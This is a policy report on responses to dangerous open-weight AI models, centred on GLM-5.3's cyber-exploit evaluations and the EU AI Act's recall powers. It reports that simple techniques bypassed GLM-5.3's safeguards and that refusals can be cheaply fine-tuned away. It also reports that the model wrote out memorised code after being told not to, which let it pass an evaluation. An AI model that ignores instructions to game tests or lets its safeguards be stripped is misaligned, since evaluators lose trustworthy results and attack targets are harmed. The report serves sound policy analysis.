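# What authorities can do when a released open-weight AI model is found to be dangerous

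## What changes once a model's weights are public

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Many commercial AI models are instead hosted, which means the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. Some models of both kinds are now good enough at dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, that governments test their abilities. If a test finds a dangerous capability in a hosted model, the developer can quickly change the model or withdraw it, but it can't do the same to copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

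Once a model's weights are public, governments, file-hosting sites and cloud companies have only indirect measures left. They can take down files, keep the model off official devices, restrict trade with its developer, regulate the companies that run it, or warn people. An authority may have the power to order a measure that does not lower the risk. A concrete case arose in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

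### Weights, hubs and derivatives

A model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files. Z.ai's page for an earlier model, *GLM-5*, gives its size as 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common way of storing them, the files take up about 744 gigabytes. That is far too large for an ordinary home computer to run, but manageable for a company with suitable servers or anyone willing to rent them.

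Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" to the often-used "open source" for such models, because most developers publish neither the training code nor the data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licence conditions. Z.ai attached very few conditions to GLM-5.2, which it published in June 2026. Its launch material, as quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, offered the model under the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, with "no regional limits".

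Developers usually publish through a hub, a site that stores and distributes model files. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, gives Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as examples. A hub page also explains how to use the model. Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.2*, for example, has instructions for using it with programming libraries, on a local machine, or through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them.

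Anyone with the files can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on extra examples. The altered model is called a derivative. Most derivatives are made for ordinary, useful purposes, and Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. But people can also make a derivative that will help with any request. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that derivatives of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

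### Four routes to the same model

People can access an open-weight model in four ways, and an authority that wants to obstruct access must deal with a different party for each.

The simplest way to use the model is through the developer's own app or programming interface. A developer that publishes a model's weights can also sell the model as a hosted service, as Z.ai does. On that service, the developer can log requests, block accounts, add filters and switch the service off, just as the developer of a closed model can.

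The second way to use an open-weight model is through an inference provider, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a typical sales page, lists separate prices for input and output. The provider can also monitor and refuse customers, but only on its own servers. If it drops a model, its customers can switch to another provider that has the same files.

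Users can also download the model and run it on a private machine or one rented from a cloud company, where the developer can't see how they use it. At one point, Hugging Face listed 442,064 downloads of *GLM-5.3*, which required no approval to download. That figure is a poor guide to how many people have the model, because one person can download it many times and one download can serve a whole company.

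The last route is through a derivative that somebody else has made. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers by skill, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to organisations with the resources of a developer, and point out that people in one tier can help those in another. A skilled team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for people without that skill to download. The derivative can then spread by the other routes, since a provider can host it and a user can run it at home.

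People who download a model's weights still need the hardware to run it. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from private copies of those models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. For people without a suitable server, the practical ways to use these models are the developer's interface and inference providers, both of which go through a company.

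### Which measure touches which route

Five measures recur in public discussion of how to respond to a released model. A hub can remove the files. A government can ban the model from its own devices and purchases. It can put the developer on an export-control list, such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. It can also restrict companies that host the model or use it in their business, and it can publish a warning. The table shows where each measure would take effect, assuming the authority has the legal power to act.

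| Measure | Developer's app or interface | Inference provider | Downloaded copy | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hubs | No effect | Providers that hold the files can keep running them | Stops new downloads from that hub; existing copies remain | Only if the hub finds and removes it as well |
| Bans on government devices and purchases | Blocks government users | Blocks government users, if the ban covers the model as well as the app | Covers government machines only | Depends on the wording of the ban |
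| Export-control listing of the developer | Does not block users directly; can limit what the developer buys to run the service | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Restrictions on companies that host or use the model | Can reach the developer or its business customers, where the authority has jurisdiction | Direct effect within the jurisdiction | Reaches companies, not private users | Reaches companies, if the rule covers derivatives |
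| Public warnings | Inform users, block nobody | Inform providers and customers, block nobody | Inform users and likely targets, block nobody | Inform users and likely targets, block nobody |

When people use a model through a company, an authority can direct its measures at that company. When someone already has the files on their own machine, the only measure in the table that can reach them is the warning, which they can ignore. Rented servers are an intermediate case. The cloud company could in principle cut off a customer, but it sells computing power and may not know which model the customer is running.

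Derivatives are difficult to deal with because someone has to recognise them. One Hugging Face user re-uploaded GLM-5 under the name X-5. That copy is easy to find because it carries the note "Duplicate from zai-org/GLM-5", but nothing obliges other uploaders to include one. Researchers have methods for inferring from the weights alone which model descends from which. According to Casper and colleagues, charting a hub the size of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and the methods cannot yet handle models merged from several parents or models whose uploaders deliberately hide their origin.

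### Why nobody can reverse a release

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which at the time of the paper was being downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found something equally bad in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its page and published a corrected version, but it could not have made anybody switch.

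Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for download, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, made the same statement and added that nobody can ensure that existing copies receive safety updates. A repair to a hosted model reaches every user at once, whereas a repair to published weights is a separate file that users can choose not to install. Users who want the flaw have the strongest reason to avoid the repair.

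The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw the model. Anyone who holds the weights can also cheaply remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

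Timing makes this worse, because people can copy a model's weights before testers find a hazard. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), which tests models for the US government, completed its assessment on 8 July. Three weeks is quick for a technical evaluation, but anyone could take a copy during that time. This is why much of the writing on open-weight risk concentrates on the period before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and Tse and colleagues recommend giving vetted partners access first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Their framework offers no recall procedure for a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release. They write that mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses", mainly through hubs and the companies that deploy the model.

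Action after a model's release can still be useful. Nobody can undo the existence of copies, but it can become harder for a newcomer to find one or for a person without a server to use one. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal from hubs is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has rehosted or stored. Casper and colleagues likewise accept that withdrawing a model from service can make it much less accessible. Neither work quantifies the effect.

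Legitimate users value the permanence of released weights. UK AISI says one benefit of open weights is that they offer a dependable base that providers cannot change or retire. A hospital that builds a system on a downloaded model to keep patient data on its own premises relies on this permanence, which also makes it hard for regulators to withdraw a dangerous model.

### What counts as reducing risk

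In the rest of this report, a measure reduces risk if it leads to less harmful use than would otherwise have occurred, even after accounting for misuse that shifts elsewhere and for equivalent models that appear later. Harmful use means use that does damage. If an attack fails because a company was warned and fixed its software, that counts as prevented harm, even though the attacker had full use of the model.

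Displacement is the shift of users from a blocked source to another source of the same model or an equivalent one. Suppose a restriction blocks a source that 60 people a month would use to do harm. If 45 of them switch to another provider or download a copy, the restriction stops only 15 of the 60. A drop in downloads or app use is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a restriction has reduced harm. The missing users may have moved to another source, or they may have been harmless. Harmless users are presumably the majority and have the least reason to look for a way around the restriction.

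The effect also lasts only until an equally capable, unrestricted model with public weights appears. If that happens after four months, the 15 people have what they wanted and the total stops at 60 person-months. The wait can be short, since UK AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed on cyber tasks about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lead among open-weight models changes even faster. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable as of June 2026, and CAISI has since found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, outperforms it. A delay still helps if defenders use it. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

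This way of counting is close to what the literature calls marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release may add only a little to what was available the month before, yet these small additions can compound into a large one. A similar problem arises when a restriction is judged by its effect on a single model. Restricting one model may achieve almost nothing if three equivalents are easy to download, but applying the same restriction to all four might achieve a good deal.

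The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and even what happened is mostly unobservable for private copies. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking the spread, use and impact of open-weight models among the basic obstacles to managing their risks. Hubs can count downloads and providers can count requests, but these counts don't measure what people do with copies they run privately.

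## Test results that have labelled released models dangerous

Five organisations tested GLM-5.3 between August and October 2026, and all five found it better at hacking than the earlier open-weight models they compared it with. They were Z.ai itself, CAISI, Anthropic (the US developer of the Claude models), the security research firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute. They measured what the model could do in a test environment, not harm done to anyone.

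### How testers measure hacking ability

Four of the five used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a real flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. The model gets a version of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that fixed it. It then has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make V8 do what an attacker wants.

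*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) criticizes older benchmarks for counting a crash as a success, because crashing a program is much easier than controlling it. The new benchmark checks for 16 capabilities in each task. Reaching the faulty code earns a little credit, and full marks require arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions they choose. A model can earn many points for the easier capabilities without ever taking control of a program, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half the attempts produced a working attack.

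Other tests measure whether a model can carry an attack through a whole network. UK AISI uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete the path by itself.

### The findings on GLM-5.3

Z.ai published its own scores first, reporting 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios, that put the model ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* lists a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and says the cyber ability developed "faster than we expected". Z.ai built both models on the same base model and attributes the whole improvement to later training, which included practice on cyber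 tasks. Another developer might therefore be able to train a similar ability into GLM-5.2, whose weights have been public since June. That possibility complicates any plan to restrict GLM-5.3 alone.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far and put it around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

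On 29 September, Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders, through its Project Glasswing, because it could build complete exploits by itself. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). Chance would often produce a gap this small in samples of this size, so the test gives little reason to rank either model above the other.

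Anthropic also has a private benchmark for attacks on compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target's execution in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. With only four successes, GLM-5.3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

Kumari reports that in one session working directly with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws to build a working exploit from them. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between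 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Irregular, which reported in October, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. It used 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, complete stages that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Closed models have done far better in separate tests, completing 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the model that completed 9 of 10, and The Straits Times cautions that the tests were not identical.

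The Japanese institute published its results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a failed first run and a second run with corrected settings. In the first, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below the 2.80 of its weaker predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs contained no call to the tool that scores exploits in 32 of GLM-5.3's 41 tasks, so the model got no credit for anything it might have written in them. The institute changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the top level, in seven tasks and came one level short in an eighth. Opus 4.8 reached the top level in one task and GLM-5.2 in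 none.

| ExploitBench tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Method for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 24.4% | Developer's own test |
| CAISI | About 61% | 21.4%, later 24% | Best of three attempts per task |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | 3.8% | 17.5% | One attempt per task |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected run | 52.1% | 21.0% | One attempt per task |

If the faulty run is excluded, the testers agree that GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. CAISI's higher figure is unsurprising because it took the best of three attempts, which can only raise a score.

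### Earlier findings and the lag behind closed models

Government testers had been following Chinese open-weight models for months before GLM-5.3, and their earlier findings were milder. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that its overall capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some of them were private, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. In the cyber part of the evaluation, a set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, based on a subset of the puzzles.

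To turn scores like these into months, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, converts the abilities to a points scale, and compares each model with earlier ones of similar ability. A 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. These scores cover five subjects, one of which is cyber.

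GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, far below the 57.2% scored by Mythos Preview, the strongest closed model in the comparison. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks presented without malicious framing.

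Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became the new open-weight leader in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two agencies took this as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access.

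UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like one released five months before it. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, its internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

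UK AISI also warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. About four months after that jump, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in producing complete exploits on ExploitBench. Other measures suggest that open-weight models are catching up more slowly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with CAISI's estimate of four. Irregular's scenarios also point to a wide gap on long attacks.

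The lag depends on the task, so averaging it across tasks would be misleading. Someone planning defences against browser exploits may have about four months after a closed model shows a new ability, while someone worried about automated attacks on whole networks may have longer.

The lag can also understate the danger. CAISI tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to find the most they could do, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on. For a criminal without special access, an open-weight model that is four months behind may therefore be the most capable hacking tool available.

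### Whether a finding can arrive before the weights

Some developers leave time for testing before anyone can copy a model. They announce the model, or give some users access through an interface, and publish the weights later.

| Model | Launch | Weights | First government finding | Finding compared with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 May (CAISI) | At most a month after |
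| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | Completed 8 July (CAISI) | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Planned by 27 July | 23 July (UK AISI and CAISI) | 4 days before the last planned date |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August, for selected partners | Planned for about 28 August | 17 September (CAISI) | About 20 days after |

GLM-5.2 had no such interval, and private testers were the first to report on it. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had results within nine days of the release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI dated its full report 8 July, but the text cites Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished the published version at least a month after the weights came out.

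UK AISI and CAISI needed only a week to test Kimi K3, which shows that a government finding can come in time. The quick assessment was less thorough, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their tests. They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had downloaded the weights, run the model on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. Outsiders also can't alter the weights through an interface, so testing before release can reveal little about what derivatives will do.

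The two agencies' main message was that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the best closed models. The completed network attack and the finding that safeguards had not prevented exploit development gave officials some grounds to ask Moonshot to wait, but the report made no such request.

GLM-5.3 had a longer interval of two weeks, but CAISI did not publish until it was over. During that time, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and the public had to rely mainly on the company's own scores. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills approach the state of the art. The assessments by Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute all came at least a month after the planned release.

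Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 52.1% that the Japanese institute later measured, and had said from the start that the model could be hazardous. An authority willing to act on a developer's own admission would have been warned two weeks before the weights were due for release. DeepSeek's flattering figures show why officials might not want to rely on developers in general, though a developer has less reason to exaggerate when a high score could bring restrictions.

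Quick tests can also give false reassurance. If the Japanese institute had published its first run, it would have wrongly reported that GLM-5.3 was worse at exploits than its predecessor. The score was implausibly low, and the institute found the error in its test by reading the logs. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. Even after correcting the run, the institute could not tell which of its three changes had fixed the problem.

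Slower testing, by contrast, can produce results that are out of date when they are published. On 2 October, the same institute published a study of GLM-5.2 and two Claude models, and concluded that the spread of advanced exploit-writing ability to open-weight models had so far been limited. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about five weeks. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute tested the newer model because it could not assume that the earlier gap still held, and four weeks later it published a very different result.

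### What the findings establish

These tests are good evidence of capability, because the testers ran the code. In ExploitBench, a program checks whether an exploit takes control of V8, so a model can't earn the top marks with a convincing description of an attack. The test environments are much easier than real ones, though. The Japanese institute points out that ExploitBench runs V8 alone, while a real browser has further protections, including a sandbox that confines any code the attacker runs. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the goal that its designers built in. Success there shows that a model can link many steps together, but not how often it would get through a well-defended company's network.

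Models may also do well partly because they remember the answers. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. The model had probably seen much of the original code in training, and a model that remembers the original can spot the planted change by comparison. Irregular's review of the successful runs found that remembered code had contributed to roughly 80% of them. According to Help Net Security, memory provided an early clue in some of these runs and only supported something the model had already found in others, so the 80% is not the share of successes that were false. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers.

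Irregular has also seen closed models use memorized code. Memorization is therefore a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for comparisons between models, unless one model was trained on much more of the test material than another.

ExploitBench has a similar problem because the flaws it uses are all publicly known. GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, or even finished exploits. A memorized exploit still works against unpatched computers, and many attacks use old flaws, but reproducing one is poor evidence that a model can discover new flaws. Anthropic's sessions with GLM-5.3 are better evidence of discovery, since the researchers were looking for unreported flaws. But those researchers were experts working alongside the model, so their results don't show what a beginner could achieve with it.

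Anthropic also competes with Z.ai. It sells access to closed models and would gain if customers or governments came to see open-weight ones as too risky. There is little sign that this influenced its ExploitBench numbers. Its figure of 12% for complete exploits is lower than the Japanese institute's 17% (7 of 41), though the two may have counted success slightly differently. Anthropic's private benchmark and hands-on sessions have no comparable outside check. Its comparison of safeguards is accurate but limited, and its design favours hosted models.

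The agencies have not said how much capability is too much, which makes these findings harder to act on. CAISI's stated aims in its GLM-5.2 report are to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare it with earlier models. Its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation and the joint report on Kimi K3 likewise consist of scores, comparisons and descriptions of method. UK AISI goes a little further in its study of the lag, urging defenders to prepare and saying that several strategies could reduce the risk from open-weight models. None of these four documents sets a score at which a model becomes unacceptable or requires anyone to act when a model reaches it.

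According to Kumari, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed an important threshold in cyber capability. Anthropic was describing a change in what open-weight models can do, which doesn't give a hub or a government a rule to apply. An official who reads these reports and decides that GLM-5.3 is too dangerous still has to find a legal power that covers the case.

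## What the law allows authorities to order

Of the EU, the US, the UK and China, only the EU has a law, the AI Act, that expressly provides for the recall of an AI model. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). That was less than four weeks before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. US officials would have to rely on powers written for other products, and the courts might not allow their use against a publication. The UK has no general power over released models. China has strong powers over its own developers but none over copies abroad.

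### From an expert alert to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission powers over the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which normally means the developer rather than an inference provider. These powers form a sequence, but the Commission can skip some steps.

The sequence can start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office. Under *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the developer. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel to support it. The panel doesn't have to show that the model has harmed anyone, so a published hazard finding such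 as CAISI's on GLM-5.3 could supply the facts.

*Article 91* then lets the Commission ask the developer for documents and information. If the answers don't show whether the developer is following the rules, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. *Article 92* also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale risk from the most capable models, without asking for information first. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model. It could download the files of an open-weight model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, so an uncooperative developer would find it hard to block the tests.

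Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer meet its legal obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, it would let the Commission request a recall without running any tests of its own. A court might reject that reading because it would require less evidence for the most drastic measure than for a milder one.

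The Commission can also talk to the developer before it requests anything. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to take protective measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. For example, a developer that had announced a dangerous capability but not yet published the weights could commit to delaying publication longer, though it could offer much less once the weights were published.

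Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 93 "request". The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

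None of these articles lets the Commission delete files itself or order a hub to delete them. The articles also set no deadline for moving from an alert to a request. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 would have left little time to complete the sequence.

### When the open-source exemption falls away

The AI Act has lighter rules for free and open-source models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists three duties that their developers may be exempt from: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for developers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Article 93, which covers recall requests, is not on the list, so a developer can't refuse such a request just because its model is open source.

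To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share the model without monetisation. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 looks permissive enough, but some newer Chinese licences may not be. They require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to a joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

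The exemption also ends if the model counts as having systemic risk. The developer must then test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

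It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 exceeds the threshold. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in the training data. Z.ai's figures for the earlier GLM-5 are 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. This gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or two-thirds of the threshold. If GLM-5.3 started from a similar base, its extra training may or may not have taken it over the line.

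Training computation is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of hacking ability in particular. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the relationship between computation and capability changes as training methods become more efficient. They would give more weight to direct tests of dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.3 supports their view, since Z.ai attributes the model's improved hacking ability to later training.

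If the model is below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate it as posing systemic risk, and the developer could object that the model trails the leading ones. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. CAISI put GLM-5.3 four months behind the leading US systems. On a strict reading, an open-weight model that is always a few months behind might never qualify.

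The Commission treats equivalent impact as an alternative to equivalent capability, and it could reasonably argue that a model anyone can run without safeguards may have as much impact as a stronger one behind a filter. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview would also support its argument. But the Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

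The compliance deadline is 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. GLM-5.3 is too recent to qualify for this extra time.

### Reaching a developer outside the EU

The Act applies to a Chinese company that places its model on the EU market, even if the company has no office or paying customers in Europe. Uploading the files to a public hub for direct download is enough, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The definition also covers models that a business supplies free of charge.

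A developer can try to avoid this by expressly excluding the EU. If another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the original developer remains responsible unless it has excluded the EU in this way, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Z.ai instead offered GLM-5.2 with "no regional limits".

If a model has systemic risk, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can demand information through that person. But this doesn't give the Commission control over servers in China. A developer with no European assets might ignore both the request and any fine, especially if its European users pay it nothing. A company that wants to sell hosted access or sign European business customers has more reason to comply.

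Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that Chinese developers were among the companies that received its first questions under the Act, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report.

Derivatives are harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidance, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. That much computation would cost millions of dollars for a model the size of GLM-5, while removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The people who make the most worrying derivatives will therefore almost never use enough computation to take on those duties.

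The law is less clear about someone who uploads another copy. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, includes a person who uploads a model to an online repository among the Commission's examples of a provider. The Act's own definition is narrower. It requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and someone who re-uploads Z.ai's files under a new name has done neither.

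### What "recall" can mean for copied files

The Act defines recall only for an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, and not for a model. The version with the July 2026 amendments, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, keeps that wording. It defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. It defines a withdrawal as any measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

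If a court borrowed these definitions for models, the word "aiming" would let a developer carry out a recall by closing its hosted service, deleting its download pages, and telling users to erase their copies, even if nobody erased anything. If a recall counted only when the copies disappeared, it would require something that no developer can do. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 93, which applies only where a measure is "appropriate".

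The definition of recall also refers to systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It would therefore not cover a hobbyist with a private copy, and a criminal would ignore a recall notice.

Companies have more reason to respond to a recall notice. A bank or hospital might stop using the model to avoid legal trouble, and an inference provider might stop hosting it. But these are mostly legitimate users.

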